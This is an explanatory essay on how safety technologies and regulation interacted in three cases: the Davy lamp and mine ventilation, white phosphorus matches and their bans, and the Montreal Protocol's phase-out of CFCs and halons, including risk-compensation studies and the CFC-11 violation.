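The 1835 committee tested every known lamp in a laboratory, and only one, by Upton and Roberts, did not fail. Five years later, no northern mine was using it. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843) explains that the lamp went out when carried at walking pace. The South Shields Committee, a group of local men who had spent three years studying mine accidents, feared that frustrated miners would tamper with it and make it more dangerous than an ordinary Davy lamp.

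These men were more worried about ventilation. They thought owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while neglecting fresh air, which carries gas away before it can explode. In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet wide ventilated at least 70 miles of passages. Two years later, Hansard recorded a petition in which 3,000 Durham colliers also blamed bad ventilation for fatal accidents.

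Cost helps explain the neglect. Buddle said that sinking and equipping a pit could cost more than £30,000, while a Davy lamp cost five or six shillings. Owners also could not insure their collieries, so no insurer had a reason to demand better ventilation in the way that Chicago's insurers demanded brick.

### What a death rate would show

The total number of deaths cannot show whether each miner was safer. Suppose that 10,000 miners work in ordinary pits and 20 of them die each year. A lamp halves their risk, so 10 die each year. Owners then use the lamp to open gassier pits, where 4,000 more miners work and 12 die each year. Annual deaths have risen from 20 to 22, but the average risk has fallen by about a fifth, and the original miners' risk has halved.

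Something like this may have happened in the north-east. James reports that deaths per million tons of coal there rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards and then declined slowly, except in 1844. This is better evidence than the committee's totals, and it favours the lamp. But deaths per ton can also fall because each miner digs more coal, even if his work is no safer, and gunpowder did make miners more productive. The years just before the lamp were also unusually bad. Besides the Felling explosion, a flood that no lamp could have prevented killed 75 people at Heaton colliery in 1815.

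### Risk compensation

The best-known argument about whether people take more risks when they feel protected concerns cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required equipment such as seat belts and collapsible steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the rules. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate deaths without the rules, and found that the rules had made almost no difference to the total. His figures over time suggested that fewer people inside cars were dying but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove less carefully.

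Injury researcher Leon Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists together with pedestrians. Motorcycling was growing quickly, so this could make cars appear to have become more dangerous to other people. When Robertson later compared cars built before and after the rules, he found fewer deaths among occupants of the newer cars and no matching increase among pedestrians. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some signs of riskier driving, but the rules still saved many lives overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless.

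Some protection changes behaviour more than seat belts do. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich followed a taxi fleet where some cars had anti-lock brakes, which help drivers keep control while braking hard. The taxis with these brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took more risks. One likely reason is that drivers can feel better brakes working and use them to drive faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

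The safety lamp was more like the brakes, because owners could use it to get more coal. But a colliery owner who opened a gassier pit was mostly risking other people's lives, whereas Peltzman's drivers were risking their own. Owners could also open such pits without anyone becoming careless, because the lamp made new work possible. Some people make a similar complaint about AI safety research, saying that it speeds up AI.

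There is less evidence that the miners themselves became careless. In 1842 a Royal Commission reprinted *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility* of the Davy lamp, a leaflet for colliers in the Oldham district that criticizes their "indifference" to precautions against firedamp. The leaflet does not show that they were more careful before they had lamps. Miners also had other reasons to take risks. Boal (2018), in *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining*, studied about 500 mines where employers paid miners by the amount of coal they loaded, and estimated that working 10% faster led to about 5% more deaths. Miners who slowed down to work more safely would therefore have earned less.

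### Inspectors and falling death rates

The 1835 committee thought owners of some mines should have to use safety lamps, but it proposed no law. Parliament acted first on a different problem, banning women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in 1842. The inspector appointed under that law did not have to examine the mines for gas.

After more large explosions, Parliament passed an inspection law in 1850. Government inspectors could enter any colliery, above or below ground, and owners had to keep accurate plans and report fatal accidents within 24 hours. There were only four inspectors at first. A new law in 1855 set seven general rules, including a requirement for adequate ventilation, and the number of inspectors rose to twelve.

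Some obvious dangers remained legal for years. The South Shields Committee had wanted a law requiring two separate shafts in every new mine. In January 1862 part of a pumping engine fell down the only shaft at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, cutting off the way out and the air supply, and 204 people died. Parliament then banned the working of mines with only one exit.

Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that the overall death rate in British mines fell by more than half in the two decades before 1872. By the late 1890s hardly any miners were dying in gas explosions, although Britain was producing more than four times as much coal as in 1850.

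Murray and Silvestre give most of the credit for the fall in death rates to better lamps, ventilating fans and safer explosives. They argue that effective inspection began only with a stronger law in 1872, after much of the fall, and that death rates rose for a few years after that. This may undervalue the earlier inspectors, who had been at work for most of the period in which the rate halved. Using statistical tests that also draw on French and Prussian data, Murray and Silvestre found that having more fans was associated with fewer deaths from explosions, and that a German law requiring closer inspection was associated with fewer deaths from collapsing roofs and walls.

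The stronger air currents from fans carried away more gas, but they could also blow out the old lamps. As late as 1868 nearly all British safety lamps were versions of designs from before 1820, which worked best in still air. A miner whose lamp went out had to walk as far as three miles to have it relit, or risk relighting it where he was. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a lamp that could withstand a light breeze, and in 1851 Belgium required its mines to use it.

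## Poisonous matches: a safe substitute that needed a ban

Unlike coal owners, match makers had a harmless alternative to their most dangerous product, but most of them ignored it for decades. The dangerous matches were made with white phosphorus, which destroyed the jawbones of people who worked with it. Factory rules made the disease rarer, and a charity tried to persuade customers to buy a safe match, but only bans ended the disease in match factories. One early ban failed because nobody had a good enough replacement for the outlawed match.

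### How match making destroyed jaws

Early friction matches often failed to light. In 1830 the French chemist Charles Sauria put white phosphorus in the match head, which made matches much easier to ignite, according to Compound Interest's *The Chemistry of Matches*. These matches would light on almost any rough surface.

*The dark history of Frutigen's match factories* (Egli, 2025) describes how workers made these matches in a poor Swiss valley that supplied about half the country. They fixed some 3,000 wooden splints in a frame, and a specialist dipped the ends in a paste of white phosphorus, potassium nitrate, chalk and glue. Other workers, many of them children, packed the dried matches in boxes. The phosphorus gave off fumes throughout, and particles of it passed from people's hands to their mouths.

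Most doctors thought the phosphorus reached the bone through decayed teeth, although some reported the disease in workers with sound teeth. The gums swelled, teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly died. Doctors called this phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it "phossy jaw". Often the only way to stop it was to cut out the dead bone, sometimes a whole jaw. Rudolf Schmid started work in a Frutigen match factory at the age of nine. At 24 he lost the left half of his lower jaw and could eat only soft food from then on.

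In a medical history of the disease, Fischer puts the death rate among patients as high as 40%. It was much lower in the United States, where investigators found more than 150 cases around 1909, four of them fatal.

The table shows how common the disease was among workers exposed to phosphorus. The Frutigen figures come from Egli, and the others come from Ward's *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (1926).

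| Place and period | Exposed workers | Known cases | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frutigen, 1850–1900 | 200 | more than 100 | 1% |
| Britain and Ireland, 1893–1898 | 1,700 | 37 | 0.4% |
| Sweden, 1901–1905 | 1,100 | 27 | 0.5% |
| Sweden, 1906–1910 | 1,200 | 15 | 0.25% |
| Sweden, 1911–1915 | 600 | 6 | 0.2% |

At 1% a year, about one worker in ten would fall ill within a decade. The true risks were probably higher, because employers hid cases. In 1898 a man who had worked for Bryant and May, a large London match company, died of phosphorus poisoning. The inquest led to the discovery of 17 cases the company had not reported, according to a newspaper story reproduced by The National Archives.

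### Safe matches that few people bought

The first substitute was red phosphorus, which the chemist Anton Schrötter discovered in 1845 by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel. It is harmless when pure. In a safety match, the red phosphorus is on the side of the box and the match head contains none. Bryant and May opened their factory in Bow, east London, in 1861 to make safety matches, according to Historic England's *Bryant and May Match Factory, Bow, Greater London*. But the company also made the poisonous kind for another forty years.

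Many people wanted a match they could strike on anything, and safety matches were useless without the box. Safety matches usually cost more too, but price was not always an obstacle. In 1898, according to Hansard, an MP told the House of Commons that British makers could sell good safety matches for 1½d (one and a half old pence) a dozen boxes, which was cheaper than some strike-anywhere matches.

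The second substitute came in the late 1890s, when two French inventors, Sévène and Cahen, developed a match head containing phosphorus sesquisulfide, a much less poisonous compound of phosphorus and sulphur. The British company Albright and Wilson began commercial production in 1899, according to Amusing Planet's *Why Matchmaking Was a Dangerous Profession in The 19th Century* (2021).

At least one attempt to sell this safer match in the United States failed. John Andrews, an economist who investigated American match factories in 1909, described it in his report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910). A few years earlier, a company had put thousands of boxes of sesquisulfide matches on the market and advertised them as a new discovery. The matches lit well, but the public knew nothing about the disease and saw no reason to pay more. The company gave up, although its president later said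 that the safe match cost less than 5% more to make.

A large box of American matches sold for about five cents, so the difference was at most a quarter of a cent per box. It was more serious for the makers, because 5% of the industry's 1905 output of $5.6 million was about $280,000, a quarter of what it paid in wages. A company that switched alone would have had to absorb the extra cost or charge more than its rivals.

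White phosphorus matches poisoned some children and started some fires, but buyers had little to fear from the jaw disease, which affected the people who made the matches. Coal miners were in a similar position when their employers opened gassier pits. France was an exception because the state had a monopoly on matches and had to compensate its own sick workers. Andrews says this expense led officials to look for a substitute, and that France banned white phosphorus in 1897 as soon as it had one. The officials may have been less eager than that, since Gordon's *Union struggle 1896–1898* describes the finance ministry turning down safe recipes while the match workers' union campaigned for a change.

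### The Salvation Army's factory

The women at Bryant and May went on strike in 1888 and ended the company's system of fines, but they kept working with white phosphorus. Three years later the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, opened its own match factory nearby. According to the London Museum, the factory was airy and well lit, with up to 150 workers and a place for them to make tea. The workers made safety matches with red phosphorus, under the brand name "Lights in Darkest England".

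The Matchgirls Memorial's *Phossy Jaw* says the factory paid about twice the usual wage, but a contemporary account on The Victorian Web says it paid only slightly more than elsewhere. In that account, the manager of a rival firm says he could pay as much if he had the same demand for safety matches.

The Salvation Army tried to create that demand. Its newspapers told members to buy only the Army's matches, listed the shops that stocked them and printed stories about deaths from phossy jaw. In one short play, a servant refuses a grocer's foreign matches at twopence (2d) a dozen boxes. The Army's own matches were more expensive. By 1897 the large boxes cost 7d a dozen and the medium ones 5d, according to *The Salvation Army match factory*, though the Army also sold a cheaper brand for 2d.

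The campaign failed to keep sales up. *‘Matches and Morals’*, a history from the Salvation Army's archive, reports that even the Army's members were said to be buying cheaper brands, and that the factory had to close temporarily in December 1894. The factory lasted about ten years before Bryant and May bought it.

The Salvation Army may have had some influence on its competitor Bryant and May, which stopped using white phosphorus in 1901. But Bryant and May had also been through a damaging court case in 1898 over unreported phosphorus poisonings, and by 1901 it could make a strike-anywhere match with sesquisulfide. The Salvation Army's factory protected very few people. Even at its largest, it had only one-thirtieth as many workers as the British and Irish match factories employed in 1896, which was about 4,300.

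### Cleaner factories

Most governments tried safety rules before a ban. They required fans, washrooms, mouthwash, separate lunchrooms and regular visits from a dentist. A Swedish law of 1870 barred anyone from spending more than six months at a time mixing the paste or dipping matches.

These rules helped where companies could afford them and inspectors enforced them. In 1908 the British Home Secretary said that ten firms still used white phosphorus, and that nine had had no cases in five years, while the tenth had had five cases. He added that this had taken "an elaborate and costly system of regulation" and that some risk remained (Hansard, 1908).

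In Frutigen the rules achieved much less. Most of the factories had fewer than 20 workers and very little money. They were supposed to hire people with good teeth, but hardly anyone poor enough to take the job had them. Wegmann (1938), in *Der Kampf gegen die Phosphornekrose in den Zündholzfabriken der Schweiz*, recalls from his time as a federal factory inspector that some factories hung up bowls of turpentine to clean the air. In one workroom, he saw a man cutting up a loaf-sized lump of phosphorus paste in thick fumes.

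### Switzerland bans white phosphorus twice

Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, when the safety match was the only good replacement, and both bans lasted. Two Danish hospitals had treated 11 cases in five years, and Ward reports no known cases in the decades after the ban. But Denmark had only seven match factories, with 256 workers, more than two-thirds of them children.

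Switzerland followed with a ban on manufacture from January 1881. The factory inspectors who recommended it had warned that none of the strike-anywhere substitutes was satisfactory. Customers refused to go back to matches that could be struck only on their box, and few manufacturers knew enough chemistry to invent a better one. Self-styled chemists travelled the country selling recipes. Some of the resulting matches, which people called *allumettes fédérales* ("federal matches"), were so explosive that a railway company complained about them catching fire in transit.

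A coming ban can push companies to develop a substitute, as it later did with ozone-destroying chemicals, but Frutigen's workshops lacked the money and skill to do so. Many secretly went back to white phosphorus. Production moved into homes, smugglers brought in foreign matches, and an expert commission found that the disease had become more common. The commission still urged parliament to keep the ban, but parliament repealed it in June 1882, and white phosphorus matches became legal again that October. Wegmann says the ban failed because the government couldn't offer people a cheap, safe match that would strike anywhere.

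The inspectors kept asking for another ban. The government proposed a state monopoly instead, but voters, including those in Frutigen, rejected it in 1895 (Bolliger 2010, *Kein Staatsmonopol gegen die Gefahren des gelben Phosphors*). In 1898 parliament banned white phosphorus matches again, and this time it authorised the government to buy safe recipes and give them to manufacturers.

Seventeen firms submitted 25 recipes. The owners of the French sesquisulfide patent wanted 250,000 francs, but Swiss law did not allow patents on chemical processes, so anyone in Switzerland could use their recipe for free. Most of the government's experts opposed it because of its poisonous fumes and the risk of explosion. The government licensed it anyway from December 1900, one factory at a time. The matches satisfied the public, and Egli says there were no new cases of the disease after the ban took effect.

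Comparing the two bans comes close to testing what a substitute adds, because they covered the same poison in the same country within twenty years. But the second law also restricted imports of white phosphorus itself, required a licence for every factory and confined production to buildings used for nothing else. These rules would have made secret production harder even without a substitute.

### The Berne Convention

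Countries that exported matches had another reason to hesitate before banning white phosphorus, since their manufacturers could lose foreign customers to countries that still allowed it. Belgian makers found their safety rules so irksome that by 1895 they wanted a ban, but only if other countries adopted one too.

In 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a treaty in Berne to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The import ban protected their manufacturers from cheaper poisonous matches made abroad. Compliance was fairly easy to check because there were few factories and chemists could test a match for white phosphorus.

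Britain at first refused to sign the treaty, but it passed its own law in December 1908, effective January 1910, and joined. British manufacturers had agreed to the law. According to Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, one member of parliament suspected that they expected it to shut out foreign competitors and let them raise prices.

### The United States taxes the match out of existence

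Doctors assured Alice Hamilton, a physician who studied industrial diseases, that American match factories were too clean for phossy jaw. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) quotes her account of the evidence Andrews then showed her. Government agents had visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories, talked to the managers and found 16 cases. Andrews visited the homes of workers at just three of the factories and found 82 cases. One of those factories was modern and well equipped, and its workers had been under a dentist's care.

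Andrews was a leader of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reformers who now campaigned for a ban. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, explains why they asked for a tax instead. No state wanted to act first, for fear that its match factories would move to another. Congress could act for the whole country, but at the time it could not regulate manufacturing within a state. It could tax, and the Supreme Court had already upheld taxes heavy enough to drive a product off the market, including one on coloured margarine in 1904. Russia had also shown that such a tax could work. It had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905, and by 1906 only one Russian match in fifty contained the poison.

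The Diamond Match Company, the largest American maker, owned the US patent on sesquisulfide matches. It had denied that its workers were getting the disease, and it began to help the campaign only after the reformers had documented cases. It then offered to let its competitors use the patent if white phosphorus became illegal. Several competitors signed licences in 1910. When a congressman asked their representative whether they thought this was good business, he replied that they had signed "through fear of impending legislation". The prospect of a ban was therefore spreading the substitute before Congress had voted.

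A law that left everyone dependent on one company's patent would still have been hard to defend. Diamond first handed the patent to trustees. At their request, President William Howard Taft asked the company to give it up altogether, and it did so on 28 January 1911, allowing anyone to make the safe match without paying royalties.

Congress took another fourteen months to pass *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912). From July 1913 manufacturers had to pay two cents per hundred matches, which added 10 cents to a box of 500 and 20 cents to a box of 1,000, when such boxes sold for about five cents. A manufacturer who tried to evade the tax could lose the factory and go to prison for up to three years. Congress also banned imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914, since it did have power over foreign trade.

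### Whether the ban needed the substitute

The American tax would probably have failed in 1912 without sesquisulfide. American factories made very few safety matches, so a ban would have removed the ordinary household match with little to replace it. Andrews based his case on a harmless alternative that cost almost the same, and the manufacturers' support depended on being able to make it. Finland and Denmark show that a small country could manage with safety matches alone, but Switzerland's first ban shows that the same approach could go badly.

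Safety matches might eventually have replaced poisonous ones without a ban in some places. By 1904 they had replaced so many in Norway that only 88 people there still worked with white phosphorus, and Bryant and May switched nine years before British law required it. But in the United States, competition over tiny differences in price kept poisonous matches on the market even after a company had started selling a good alternative. A ban removed the price disadvantage of switching first.

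Diamond's gift of the patent made the law fairer and easier to pass. Sharing the patent on the terms Diamond had already offered might have been enough to end the disease, though competitors would still have depended on Diamond. The investigation was harder to replace, because as long as doctors and manufacturers could say that American factories had no phossy jaw, there was no case for changing the match.

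### Countries and trades that came late

Sweden, the home of the safety match, banned the domestic sale of poisonous matches but let factories make them for export. Between 1901 and 1915, at least 48 Swedish workers developed the disease, many of them while making matches for export. Sweden banned the manufacture of poisonous matches in 1920 and joined the Berne Convention the same year.

Japan joined in 1921, Belgium in 1922 and China in 1923, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*. Before China's ban took effect in 1925, a survey there found about 40 cases in an industry with perhaps 15,000 workers. Its author thought the real number was much higher, because doctors missed the disease and sick workers went home to villages far from any hospital that might diagnose it.

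The American law covered only matches. When Ward investigated the fireworks industry in 1925, three factories were still using white phosphorus in small fireworks with names like "spit devil" and "son-of-a-gun", which were popular with children. Only 71 people in these factories worked with phosphorus, but 14 employees had developed the disease over the years and two of them had died. One manufacturer told the government that he wanted to stop using white phosphorus but could not until his competitors did, and asked for a federal ban. In January 1926 the manufacturers' association voted to support the government's efforts to remove white phosphorus from fireworks.

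## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a ban that produced its own substitutes

Match makers could get a safe recipe before most governments banned the poisonous one. But when governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and many spray cans, companies had no replacement ready for several major uses. Much of the work on substitutes came after governments signed the agreement, the Montreal Protocol, which has since ended nearly all CFC production for the uses it controls. The protocol also covers halons, which were among the best fire extinguishing agents available.

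### How the chemicals destroy ozone

CFCs began as a safety measure. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, found that CFCs, which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, could cool refrigerators without catching fire or poisoning anyone. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

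CFCs are harmless near the ground because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which lies 9 to 22 miles above the ground and blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). At that height, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

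Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom away from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can repeat the process thousands of times before it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride. Halons release bromine, which destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone per atom as chlorine does.

The damage is worst over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and thin clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks, leaving the ozone hole.

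### Why sunscreen could not replace a treaty

In May 1987, during the negotiations, newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats, sunglasses and sunscreen to an international agreement. Hodel disputed the reports, but the idea deserves an answer, because sunscreen does prevent some skin cancers.

Skin cancer is only part of the harm. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists harms that scientists feared in the 1970s, including cataracts, weaker immune systems, poorer harvests and damage to animals and ocean life. Sunscreen can help protect people's skin, but it can't be used to protect wheat fields or plankton.

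The damage also lasts much longer than a fire's. Chicago could rebuild in brick after its great fire, but nobody knows a practical way to remove CFCs from the stratosphere. CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant, stays in the air for about a century, so people would have had to cover up for generations after the last factory closed. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and fair-skinned people in cities such as Washington got sunburnt in about five minutes.

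### From a warning to a treaty

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* predicting that CFCs would break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. They based the prediction on laboratory chemistry, as nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Manufacturers called it speculation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if good evidence showed that they were harmful.

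Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before any law required it. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans around the same time. The European Community reduced its use of CFCs in sprays by only 30%. World production fell for several years, then rose again in the 1980s because makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics were using more. Banning sprays, the easiest use to ban, had delayed the growth in production by only a few years.

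In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that more than a third of the springtime ozone above their station had disappeared, a loss no model had predicted. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole to find out whether chlorine was the cause, and within weeks the flights confirmed that it was.

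Governments therefore acted before anyone could trace an illness to the loss of ozone. The strictest rules for London, Chicago and the match factories came only after many people had died or fallen ill.

### Which substitutes existed in 1987

Spray cans were easy to convert, but several other uses were not.

| Use | Main replacements | Situation in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Butane and propane, pumps, roll-ons | On sale for years |
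| Refrigerators and car air conditioning | HFC-134a; later isobutane in refrigerators | HFC-134a known to chemists, but no large factory made it |
| Insulating foam | HCFCs, then pentane | Some available, with doubts about performance |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water, solvents from orange peel, solder that needs no cleaning | Mostly unproven |
| Asthma inhalers | HFC propellants, dry powder | Dry powder on sale; HFC inhalers years away |

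DuPont had looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the expense. The chemicals it was considering cost several times as much, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal.

To study the treaty's effect on research, the economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with those about other air pollutants. She found that work on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987. As with Chicago's ban on wooden buildings, this is good evidence that the ban itself encouraged invention.

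Some companies found they did not need a substitute chemical. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had used CFC-113 to wash residue off its circuit boards. It changed its soldering so that there was nothing to wash off, and reported saving several times what the change had cost. In 1989 it joined AT&T and other electronics companies in a group that shared such methods freely.

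Chemists already knew of many of the replacement molecules. The treaty mostly gave companies a reason to test them, build factories for them and redesign machines around them. Companies even went back to flammable gases that CFCs had replaced. In 1993 the German company Foron, working with Greenpeace, began selling a refrigerator cooled by a mixture of propane and butane.

The substitutes also caused problems. HCFCs destroy less ozone than CFCs, but governments later agreed to phase them out too. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added them to the protocol, and 176 of its 198 members had ratified the change by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023. Flammable substitutes bring back the fire risk that CFCs had removed.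 The *2026 Progress Report* (2026), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), mentions reports of small foam makers using flammable gases without spark-proof tools or safer wiring.

### How the treaty works

**Staged cuts.** The original protocol required richer countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s and to stop increasing their halon use. Governments tightened these limits as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996 and agreed to end halon production in 1994. Faster cuts to a chemical already on the list bind every member automatically, but each country must ratify the addition of a new one.

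**More time for poorer countries.** Developing countries could at first increase their use, and had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and halons.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside it. A factory owner therefore gained little by moving to a country that had not joined, and each new member made it more costly to stay out. When a member misses its targets, governments usually respond with a plan and technical help. In November 2025 they went further and barred trade in HCFCs with North Korea, the first such suspension under the protocol.

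Since 1990 the Multilateral Fund has paid the extra costs that poorer countries bear in complying with the Montreal Protocol, such as converting a refrigerator factory. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office. In May TEAP had estimated the need at $1.28–1.76 billion. Several donor countries said such estimates were too high and that the previous round had left money unspent.

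Members can ask for an exemption to keep making a chemical for a use that is essential and has no good alternative. Asthma inhalers had one for years. Farmers had another for the pesticide methyl bromide, which they needed less as alternatives improved, and the last request came in 2025. A separate exemption for treating traded goods against pests has no end date and still accounts for about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. TEAP says nearly all the treatments done just before shipping could use an alternative.

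Every four years, panels of scientists and engineers reassess the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. The decisions of 1990 and 1992 relied on their work.

### Halons: giving up a good fire extinguisher

Halon 1301 puts out a fire by interrupting the chain reactions that hydrogen atoms and other reactive fragments sustain in a flame. Bromine from the halon captures these fragments, becomes free again and captures more. About 5% halon in the air of a room will put out most fires, and people can breathe that mixture long enough to leave. Carbon dioxide works mainly by displacing oxygen, and the amount needed to protect a room can kill anyone inside. Halon 1301 also doesn't conduct electricity or leave a mess, so owners installed it in computer rooms, telephone exchanges, museums, ships and aircraft.

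Bromine's ability to repeat the same reaction over and over also makes halon so harmful to ozone. Under the protocol, one tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11, the gas that manufacturers used for blowing insulating foam.

Richer countries could still give up new halon two years before they gave up CFCs, because most halon emissions came from leaks, false alarms, training and tests rather than from putting out fires. Engineers used to test a system by emptying it, but the National Fire Protection Association changed its standard so that they could check the room for leaks with a fan instead. The protocol stopped production but let owners keep and resell existing halon, so a bank that installed a different system could sell its old supply to an airline. In 1993 and 1994 governments asked for exemptions to make more, but the protocol's halon committee found that recycled halon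 could meet every request.

Computer rooms and similar places now use HFCs, nitrogen, argon, fine water mist, or sprinklers combined with very sensitive smoke detectors. None of these fully matches halon. According to TEAP, inert gases such as nitrogen need heavy cylinders and more space. Storing them at up to 300 times atmospheric pressure saves some room, but many poorer countries have nowhere to refill such cylinders, so a building there has no protection after one discharge. In some places only HFCs are suitable, and their price is rising as production falls.

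Aircraft have been the hardest to convert. Every kilogram matters, and a fire may start in a cargo hold that nobody can reach, hours from the nearest runway. The hold may also contain spray cans, which have become more dangerous because butane and propane have replaced the CFCs in them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration simulated a bursting spray can, low concentrations of several possible halon substitutes made the explosion worse.

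A chemical called 2-BTP can now replace halon in handheld extinguishers. AOPA UK's *halon free hand fire extinguishers* reports that British owners had to remove halon extinguishers from aircraft cabins by the end of 2025. Cargo holds and engines still depend on halon. The leading candidate to replace it in cargo holds is a blend of 2-BTP and carbon dioxide, which was still awaiting US approval in July 2026.

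TEAP expects the supply of recycled halon 1301 to run out in 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft now in production will need it for at least 50 years. It knows of no new agent under development, and any new one would take at least ten years to reach the market. Some governments therefore want to stop companies from destroying old halon, and members may eventually have to permit new production.

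Another environmental rule could make this harder. The European Union is considering a broad restriction on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds that includes 2-BTP. According to TEAP (2026), a draft opinion from an EU committee would allow 2-BTP in handheld aircraft extinguishers for 12 years but would not exempt the cargo blend. Aircraft makers are reluctant to invest in something that regulators may soon ban.

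The restriction on halon was a good trade-off overall. It ended the wasteful uses first and left aircraft with a supply for more than thirty years. But that supply probably weakened the pressure to invent a replacement. Refrigerator makers knew they would soon be unable to buy CFCs, while airlines could keep buying recycled halon.

### The CFC-11 violation

By 2010 the world had supposedly stopped making CFC-11 for foam and refrigeration. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the rise, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from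 eastern Asia.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

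China inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and set up new testing laboratories. By 2019, annual global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their recent peak, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The extra gas may have delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly. If the cheating had continued for decades, the delay would have been much longer.

The case shows that atmospheric monitoring is good at detecting cheating, but slow. Illegal production went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and the source of the rest of the increase is still uncertain. The ozone layer could withstand the delay because each illegal tonne did only a little damage.

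The World Meteorological Organization has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the protocol's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Researchers have also found about 4,000–9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained methyl bromide emissions in China.

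### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Since 2000, levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full assessment for release at the end of 2026.

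The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 the hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex and notes that ozone levels inside the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

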